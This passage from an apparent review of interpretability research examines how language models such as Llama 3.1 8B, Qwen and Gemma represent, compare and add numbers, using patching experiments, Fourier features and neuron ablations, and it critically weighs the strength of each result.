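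Hindupur and colleagues found **u** and **v**₁ with DAS, using 128 examples. For **v**₂ they used the direction in which the activations vary most, because the one DAS found partly encoded the result of the comparison. The table gives the IIA on 400 other examples, with an answer counted as correct if its first digit is right. Where requiring the whole number to be right changes the IIA, the stricter figure follows in brackets.

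| What they copied | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| At the first number, layer 13: **u** only | 94.0% | – |
| At the first number, layer 13: whole activation | 7.2% (0.3%) | – |
| At the second number, layer 13: **v**₂ only | 0% | 79.0% (78.5%) |
| At the second number, layer 13: whole activation | 0% | 98.0% (11.5%) |
| Output of the copying head: **v**₁ only | 46.0% | 0% |
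| **v**₁ and **v**₂, one patch each | 67.5% | 88.5% (88.0%) |
| Plane of **v**₁ and **v**₂ in layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% (94.0%) |
| At the second number, after layer 14: whole activation | 82.5% | 98.5% (11.5%) |
| Answer direction after layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% (65.0%) |

The plane has only two of the activation's 3,584 dimensions, but copying it has nearly the same effect as copying the whole activation after layer 14. This is good evidence that the plane contains most of the information used in the comparison. The answer direction is less general. Hindupur and colleagues fitted it to cases where the first number changed, and it works much worse when the second changes.

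The figures in brackets suggest that the model keeps the last digit separately from the size it uses for comparison. In one example, the original question had 55 and 70, and the altered one had 55 and 33. Copying the whole activation at the second number should have produced 33, but the model wrote 30, taking the 0 from 70. Copying only **v**₂ rarely caused such mixtures. The mixed answers also show that the model uses the digit in this activation. Its presence there is unsurprising, because the activation belongs to the token for that digit.

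Hindupur and colleagues found the 12 neurons in steps 3 and 4, six in each layer, by searching through 37,888 neurons. They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and kept those in the top 20 both when the first number changed and when the second did. Holding these 12 neurons at their original values made the plane patch much less effective. As in GPT-2, each neuron covers part of the range, and together they make the comparison.

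Given three numbers, the model appears to record at each one whether that number is the largest so far. The evidence for this is weaker because the patches usually shifted the probabilities without changing the answer. Hindupur and colleagues therefore measured the size of the shift instead of IIA.

### Could the direction carry only the tens digit?

A number line has to order numbers that share a tens digit, such as 61 and 68, as well as numbers that don't, such as 12 and 61. Hindupur and colleagues tested their patches only on numbers with different first digits, so that the first token of the answer would identify the number. Each test used three numbers more than 10 apart, such as 99, 61 and 12. If **u** increased only with the tens digit, giving every number from 60 to 69 the same value, it would still order every such set correctly. An IIA of 94% therefore fits a direction for the tens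 digit as well as it fits a number line.

Another of their experiments has the same limitation. They moved the activation around the plane and recorded how often the model chose the first number. The choice changed as predicted, but the grid had only one point for each tens digit (15, 25 and so on up to 95). The tests with three-digit numbers used different hundreds digits and gaps of at least 100.

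The model can order numbers that share a tens digit, since the 8,010 pairs it got right include 810 of this kind. But it could be using the units digit from a part of the activation outside the plane. Hindupur and colleagues mapped neuron activity for every fourth number from 11 to 99, and the layer-15 neurons followed the correct answer almost perfectly. However, only 19 of the 253 pairs on this grid share a tens digit, so a neuron that ignored the units digit could still look nearly perfect. Even a neuron that got all 19 right might not get its information from the plane.

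A simple, direct test would be to run the model on 68 and 64, then copy the position of 68 along **u** into a run on 61 and 64. If the direction orders numbers within a decade, the answer should change from 64 to 61. Both answers start with 6, so the test would have to score the whole number, as Hindupur and colleagues do in their appendix. Their existing experiments show that the model compares numbers along single directions, but not how finely those directions order them.

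### Does DAS find directions that the model uses?

Makelov and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, arguing that patching a subspace can change a model's output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for large numbers and −1 for small ones, and the second is 0 for every number. Later layers read only the second. DAS can still choose the diagonal between the two. Copying a large number's position along the diagonal into a small number's activation changes that activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which changes the output because the second coordinate is no longer 0. Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

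Wu and colleagues (2024) objected that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear version of the search can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. In one experiment, they reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights. Standard DAS searches only for linear subspaces, so this result doesn't apply to it directly, but it shows that a high IIA is weaker evidence that a network implements an algorithm when the search is more flexible.

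The results for **u** look worryingly like the two-coordinate example, since copying **u** alone succeeds in 94% of cases and copying the whole activation in only 7%. Both patches give the activation the same position along **u**, so later layers must also respond to something else in the activation, which counteracts the change when the whole activation is copied. This could be harmless interference from other information about the number, or **u** could owe part of its effect to a route that the model doesn't normally use. Hindupur and colleagues treat the whole patch as a reference and not as an upper limit, which is reasonable but doesn't show which explanation is correct.

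A similar concern applies to **v**₁, because only 81% of its length lies in directions the copying head can write to. A patch along **v**₁ therefore also changes the activation in ways the head never could. DAS can also overfit. When Hindupur and colleagues trained it on only 16 examples, it reached 100% on those and 69% on new ones. With 128 examples, a second training run found almost the same **u** for two-digit numbers (a cosine of 0.99), so the direction at least doesn't depend on where training started.

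The rest of the evidence depends less on DAS. Copying the whole activation at the second number transfers no information about the first number after layer 13, but it succeeds in 82.5% of cases after layer 14. The first number must therefore arrive in layer 14, where the copying head consistently attends to it. The direction **v**₂ is the direction of greatest variation, so it can't be idle like the second coordinate in the example, and the same objection doesn't apply to it. The 12 neurons also respond to the two numbers in the unaltered model. These results make the comparison at the second number's position credible, but **u** remains the least well-supported part of the account.

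They still don't show that the model needs these directions. Hindupur and colleagues claim only that changing them is sufficient to change the answer.

### Numbers with units

Comparison becomes harder when the numbers have units. To tell whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, a model could convert both to metres and compare them on a single number line. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, which did well when the quantities were far apart but made many mistakes when they were close.

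A noisy number line would also produce this pattern, so Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict the models' preferences from different cues. The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences each set of cues explained for metric lengths. In close pairs, the longer length was at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

| Cues | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in log length | 69.0% | 2.2% |
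| Log differences between the numbers and between the units, as separate cues | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

The low score for the true difference in close pairs means little, because that difference hardly varies. The 76.3% is more striking. Metric units of length differ by at least a factor of 10, so when two close lengths have different units, the one with the larger number always has the smaller unit. A model that tended to choose the length with the larger unit, or the one with the larger number, would be easy to predict from the last set of cues. Some close pairs have the same unit, however, and for those the cue "which number is larger" gives the correct answer.

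Sasaki and colleagues then used DAS to find one subspace for the difference between the numbers and another for the difference between the units. Swapping these subspaces changed the answer as predicted more often than swapping subspaces for the two converted lengths did. But each subspace had 512 dimensions, so together they used 1,024 of the model's 2,560. The experiment supports the idea that the model uses separate cues rather than fully converting the lengths to a common scale, but it can't show that either cue lies on a line.

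### An order learned from comparisons alone

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) created a comparison task without digits. They gave 100 random tokens, such as "resort" and "zebrafish", secret values from 0 to 99. They trained language models on ordinary text mixed with three-token examples, in which the last token indicated whether the first had a lower value than the second. A model could learn the order only from these comparisons.

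DAS found a single direction in the first layer that controlled the answer with an IIA of 96%. As with Qwen, this doesn't prove the order is fine-grained. A direction that sorted the tokens into only ten steps would order 90% of random pairs correctly and get half of the rest right by chance, for a total of about 95%. But the tokens had no tens digits that could have created such steps.

Huang and colleagues also trained models to add the secret values of the same kind of tokens modulo 100. Those models developed Fourier features instead. The architecture and the ordinary text were the same, so the task seems to have determined whether the models represented the values on a line or on circles. The comparison direction passed a causal test, but the researchers showed only that the Fourier features were present in the activations.

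### A comparison that uses a curve

Models can also compare numbers using curves instead of a straight line. When a model continues text with a fixed line width, it has to compare the number of characters already on the line with that width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents both numbers along curves. Attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other to estimate how much room is left, and interventions on the activations supported this account. Knowing which number is larger isn't enough for this task, because the model also has to judge whether the next word will fit. Like digit circles, a curve can keep neighbouring values further apart than a straight line of the same extent.

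T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in open models reading text with 150-character lines. In Llama 3.1 8B, three dimensions accounted for 97.1% of the variation between the average activations for different counts. In the two main dimensions, the points moved steadily around a circle, making one turn per 155 characters. A full line takes slightly less than one turn, so the angle alone gives the count, as on the period-100 circle. GPT-2's curve was much less regular, and the model predicted at most 20% of the line breaks, compared with 64% for the similarly small Pythia-410M. T-Tech did not alter the activations, so the causal evidence that models use the curve comes only from Claude.

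## How models add, May to October 2026

Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix explained addition least well in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models they tested. In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues gave a much more detailed account of how that model adds. They developed it by studying calendar questions, such as which month comes six months after August.

According to Feucht and colleagues, Llama finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. Engels and colleagues had found circles of months in language models, so Llama could instead have moved six steps around such a circle.

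Llama's mistakes suggest that it doesn't add months on a circle, where four months after November should be no harder to find than four months after January. Feucht and colleagues tested it on every starting month with every offset from one to 24 months. When the month's number plus the offset came to 12 or less, Llama was always right. When the sum was larger, taking the answer past December, it was right only 55% of the time. Llama showed the same weakness on questions about weekdays and 24-hour time.

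### Finding the addition in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find where Llama combines the month and the offset. In layer 15, attention copies the offset to the last token of the question, and the starting month arrives there by layer 18. Just before layer 18's MLP, swapping one eight-dimensional subspace changed the starting month as predicted in 93% of cases, and swapping another changed the offset in 98%. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping a subspace for the answer worked in 85% of cases. The same change took place in layer 18 for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

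*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports a similar location for sums of three-digit numbers. From about layer 16, the answer depends almost entirely on the last token, and attention in the later layers is largely unnecessary.

Feucht and colleagues tested whether calendar questions and sums share a format at this point by swapping activations between them. For example, they copied the part of the activation that holds the answer, 14, from "6+8=" into an unrelated month question. If Llama answers month questions by ordinary addition, it should then output February. These swaps worked at least 40% of the time for all three calendar tasks. For months, they worked about as often as Llama answers correctly without intervention.

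In the other direction, copying the activation for "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made Llama write 14 (8 + 6). Such swaps, including a variant described below, gave the expected number more than 60% of the time and never raised the probability of a month. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both answers are March. Both would have the same position on a circle of 12 months, so the copied activation must contain the sum before Llama converts it to a month.

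Llama often computed the correct sum even when it got the month wrong. Twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30 and 30 leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 12. Llama gets this question wrong, but copying its activation into an addition problem can make it write 30. Across the month questions that Llama failed, 63% of such swaps produced the correct sum. In those cases, the error came from converting the sum to a month. This is stronger evidence than a probe that decodes a correct answer when the model gives a wrong one, because Llama's own later layers turned the activation into the number.

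Swapping in the activation for 14 also raised the probability of 114, sometimes above that of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions because these questions never require them. Fourier features with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 would also produce this effect, since 14 and 114 share a point on all of these circles but lie far apart on a number line.

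### Where the month circle is idle

Feucht and colleagues found circles of weekdays and months in Llama. These circles were visible in every layer at the token that names the starting day or month. At the last token, where the addition happens, a circle for the answer did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, although swaps could already change the answer after layer 18.

This search could have missed a faint circle. It covered only the five directions in which the activations vary most, whereas the probes for decimal periods could use all 4,096 dimensions. The swaps are better evidence because they show that Llama distinguishes 3 from 15 at this stage.

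Llama may still use the month circle to work out that August is 8, since Engels and colleagues changed a model's answers by moving the starting month around its circle in early layers. But Llama doesn't seem to do the addition on that circle. Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama later turns 14 into February.

### Steering with enlarged circles

Feucht and colleagues tested the decimal circles by training a circular probe for each period *T* on plain sums of numbers up to 199. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Longer periods gave a strong but less sharply defined signal, and the researchers chose 50 and 100 partly because they suit decimal notation.

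They then used these probes on calendar questions. To change the sum to *n*′, they measured each circle's current radius *r* and moved the activation until the probe read

(cosine, sine) = α*r* · (cos 2π*n*′/*T*, sin 2π*n*′/*T*)

They changed all the circles relevant to a task at once. Llama's answers, averaged over the questions, followed the target for months, weekdays and hours. The probes had been trained only on sums, so their ability to select the right month is good evidence that the tasks share these features.

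However, the steering used an α of 10, which makes every circle ten times its normal size. The result shows that later layers respond to the angles, but not that the angles determine the answer when the circles are their normal size. Goodfire, where much of the work was done, acknowledges the enlargement in a footnote to its summary and calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". Steering was also less consistent than the averages suggest. It worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

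Weekdays were harder to interpret. For the swaps to work, Monday had to count as 5 instead of 1, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but the two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and the weekday steering couldn't distinguish 10 from 0 because it used only periods of 2, 5 and 10.

### Twenty-eight neurons

The neurons in layer 18 provide evidence at normal strength. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that layer's MLP, whose output lies largely in the subspace for the sum, using a cutoff they chose by eye. Nearly all the neurons that met the same cutoff for a calendar task were among these 28.

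The table shows Llama's accuracy with these neurons zeroed, and with all the others in the same MLP zeroed instead. The calendar figures are for offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 kept | The 28 zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

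The 28 neurons are therefore enough to provide most of what this MLP contributes when every other layer is left intact. The model also has other ways to add, since its accuracy without these neurons stays well above chance on all four tasks. Keeping only the 28 hurt addition mainly when both numbers were large, so the cutoff probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

The neurons fall into groups by period. A period-10 neuron responds the same way to sums that are 10 apart, and its output lies mostly in the plane of the period-10 Fourier feature. Two neurons handle parity. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only those two, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The helix experiments lacked this kind of test, which affects a single period and has a specific predicted mistake.

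The design of Llama's MLP may help explain how these neurons add. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth threshold, and multiplies the result by the other. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the offset. For example, in one period-5 neuron, one factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

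The Clock algorithm needs products of this general kind, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J computes them. But a neuron tuned to one pair of remainders also resembles an entry in an addition table, like the feature for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Clock and the addition table may both be partly right as descriptions, since each neuron responds to certain combinations of remainders and the group's combined output gives the angle.

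How plain addition works is less clear. None of the 28 neurons separates the two numbers in this way, and just before the MLP, DAS could change one number without the other in only 62% to 64% of cases. Llama may already have mixed the numbers by then.

### Adding 18 and 4

For the question of what time it will be four hours after 18:00, the angles are as follows:

| Period | Angle for 18 | Angle for 4 | Angle for the sum | Remainder |
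|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504° = 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432° = 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396° = 36° | 2 |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 22 |
| 100 | 64.8° | 14.4° | 79.2° | 22 |

The circles up to period 20 leave 2, 22, 42 and so on as possible answers. The period-50 circle rules out all of these below 100 except 22. Llama probably makes little use of the period-100 circle here, because that circle's overlap with the answer subspace was strong only in plain addition.

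Feucht and colleagues plotted the neurons' outputs on this question for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Each neuron's output is an arrow in the plane of its circle, and its length depends on how active the neuron is. Within each period, the arrows add up to one that points roughly towards 22.

### Gemma's 22 directions

Llama's method may not be typical. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts images as well as text and writes numbers one digit at a time. It tested the model on additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, given as text or as a picture of the expression.

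For each of the four combinations, they applied DAS at layer 43 of 48, to the last token before the answer. Swapping a 22-dimensional subspace replaced the whole answer in 69% to 86% of cases. They chose 22 because it was the smallest size they tested that kept at least 90% of the effect of a 32-dimensional subspace.

The directions depended on the form of the question. A subspace learned from text had only part of its usual effect on images, and vice versa. Reusing a subspace from one format in the other, for the same operation, recovered 53.2% of the effect on average, but rotating and rescaling the changes first recovered 91.4%. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* similarly reports that edits to a digit carried over from one context to another only after a rotation. If a direction fails on a new kind of prompt, the representation may therefore still be present in other coordinates.

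Juan and colleagues then split Gemma's subspace in two. To choose a digit, the model compares its final activation with an output vector for each of the ten digits. Only the differences between these vectors affect the choice, and the differences span nine dimensions. The researchers rotated the 22 directions so that nine contained all the overlap with this span. The other 13 are at right angles to it, so they can't directly affect which digit the model chooses.

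Changing only the nine directions gave the new first digit a probability of 94.7%, compared with 14.0% for changing only the 13. The 13 directions did affect the second digit. Suppose Gemma is answering 17 + 14 = 31, and the researchers insert the nine-dimensional part from a run with the answer 52 and the 13-dimensional part from a run with the answer 57. These two answers differ only in the second digit. In tests like this, Gemma wrote the answer from the 13 directions, here 57, in 69.2% of cases. When both parts came from the run with the answer 52, it wrote 52 in 79.9% of cases.

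In a further test, the researchers supplied the shared first digit and examined only the second, which followed the 13 directions in 77.6% of cases. They changed nothing at the second step, so the information must have reached it through attention to the earlier token.

### Does Gemma hold the whole number in reserve?

Juan and colleagues conclude that the 13 directions hold the complete result while the model writes it out. The decoding results partly support this. After aligning the directions between two kinds of question, they could identify the right number among 20 candidates that they had left out of the alignment 75.5% of the time. If the directions held only the units digit, the figure would be about 45%, because several candidates usually share a digit. (Random sets of 13 directions that the output layer can't read gave 38.3%, so information about the number is also spread more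 widely.)

When the nine directions came from 52 and the 13 from 67, Gemma wrote 57 in 51.6% of cases, combining the tens digit of the first number with the units digit of the second. The tens digit of 67 can probably be decoded from the 13 directions, but this test does not show that Gemma uses it. Gemma could produce two-digit answers equally well by storing the next digit or the whole number. Testing three-digit answers would help distinguish these two possibilities.

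The 13 directions also held similar information when Gemma only had to repeat a number, so they seem to represent the number the model is about to write, whether or not it has calculated anything.

### Llama and Gemma compared

Circles also appear in Gemma. For addition and subtraction, the results show little order by last digit in layer 34, begin to form a circle in layer 35 and form a clear one by layer 38. To test whether such features control the answer, Juan and colleagues ranked the directions in each model's causal subspace by how closely they align with Fourier features, then intervened on only some of them.

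| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma4-12B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for a two-digit number | 1 | 2 |
| Dimensions of the causal subspace | 16 | 22 |
| Effect recovered by the 11 most Fourier-aligned directions | 84% | 23% |
| Effect recovered by the remaining directions | little | 7% |
| Average overlap of those 11 with Fourier features | 13.1% | 2.6% |
| Steering with Fourier features gives the intended answer | 52% | about 5% |

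The gap between 84% and 23% exaggerates the difference between Llama and Gemma. Eleven directions are 69% of Llama's subspace but only half of Gemma's. The task is also harder for Gemma, because the edit has to change two digits that depend on different directions. Nine directions control the first digit and 13 affect the second, so a set of 11 can't include all nine and most of the 13. Many sets of 11 might do badly, and a fair comparison would include random ones. Even in Gemma, the Fourier-aligned half recovered about three times as much as the other half.

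Complete overlap would be 100%, so even Llama's "Fourier-aligned" directions lie mostly outside the Fourier features, and Gemma's lie almost entirely outside them. The 84% therefore doesn't mean that Fourier features alone produce 84% of the effect.

The steering results are more direct evidence, and they suggest that Llama and Gemma really do differ. Steering made the intended number the top prediction about half the time in Llama, but its success rate stayed close to chance in every layer and position tested in Gemma.

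Gemma's subspaces do contain a regularity that circles would produce. On a set of circles, adding 1 to any number is the same rotation. Juan and colleagues fitted one rotation that moves each number in text additions to the next, then applied it to numbers left out of the fit. The rotated number was nearest the correct successor in 65% to 70% of cases across all four kinds of question. But when they used the rotation to change Gemma's answers, the complete answer was right only 9.5% of the time, so this pattern, like the Fourier features, is easier to find than to use for control.

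### Possible reasons for the difference

Tokenization might explain the difference, because Llama writes 52 as one token and Gemma writes it as two. Gemma could still have circles. Each digit it writes is a remainder after division by 10, which favours periodic features according to Fu and colleagues' argument about answers split into several tokens. Gemma might therefore store each digit on its own circle, as in the base-10 account. Steering the angle of the whole number would not test this, and Juan and colleagues report no test with a separate circle for the tens digit.

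The choice of layer could also matter. Layer 18 is just over halfway through Llama, while layer 43 is nine-tenths of the way through Gemma, where the model is already preparing to output a digit. A circle could be used in the calculation around layer 35 and have little influence by layer 43, which could explain the low 23%. The choice of layer explains the failed steering less well, because Juan and colleagues tried several of the layers in which the result forms.

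The role of training is harder to assess because comparing two models can't separate the possible influences. The models differ in size, data and architecture, and only Gemma handles images. Chance may also play a part. When Fu and colleagues trained small models on sums with one-token answers, the features the models learned varied with the optimizer and the random seed.

A fourth possibility is that late layers represent digits as separate clusters rather than on a line or a circle. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-4B, which also has single-digit tokens, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. In the last layer, the activations formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. Each cluster was subdivided by whether the carry was 0, 1 or 2. The clusters for 0 and 9 were far apart, whereas on a digit circle they would be neighbours.

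Wen and colleagues propose that the language model estimates the carry as a continuous value. If the next two columns to the right sum to 14 and 11, the estimate is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. Noise should cause mistakes mainly when the estimate is close to a whole number. Qwen's errors peaked there, and a model of this process with a noise level of about 0.05 accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. On this view, the language model represents the carry along a line and the digits at separate positions.

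The error pattern is good evidence for a graded carry, but the evidence about shape is weaker. Activations in the last layer have to separate by the next digit, because the output layer computes the digit from them. The distance between 0 and 9 comes mainly from a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, a method that can distort long distances. Wen and colleagues also steered the model along a line from the cluster for 4 to the cluster for 5, but steering in that direction so close to the output would probably turn a 4 into a 5 whatever its effect on the carry.

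Single-digit tokens and the late layer together could explain much of the 23%, since layer 43 contains both the digit Gemma is about to write and the one after it, but they don't fully explain why steering failed. A useful next experiment would be to move one digit's circle in Gemma between layers 35 and 38 and measure only whether that digit changes.

### The replication in Ministral

Juan and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Ministral-3-14B, which also accepts images and writes one digit at a time. At layer 37 of 40, they split a 32-dimensional subspace into nine directions that the output layer can read and 23 that it can't. Swapping the whole subspace replaced the answer in only 30% to 40% of cases, so the subspace misses much of what the model uses.

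The different directions had the same roles as before. After alignment between different kinds of question, the 23 directions identified the right number among 20 unseen candidates 93.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for random sets of directions. Swapping only these directions barely lowered the probability of the shared first digit, from 97.9% to 97.1%. The second digit matched the swapped directions in 38.9% of cases, as often as when the nine directions came from the same number.

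This replication makes it more likely that other models also keep the next digit in directions the output layer can't read. But it includes no Fourier test, and Ministral splits numbers into tokens the same way Gemma does, so the replication can't show whether Llama or Gemma is the exception, or whether tokenization causes the difference.
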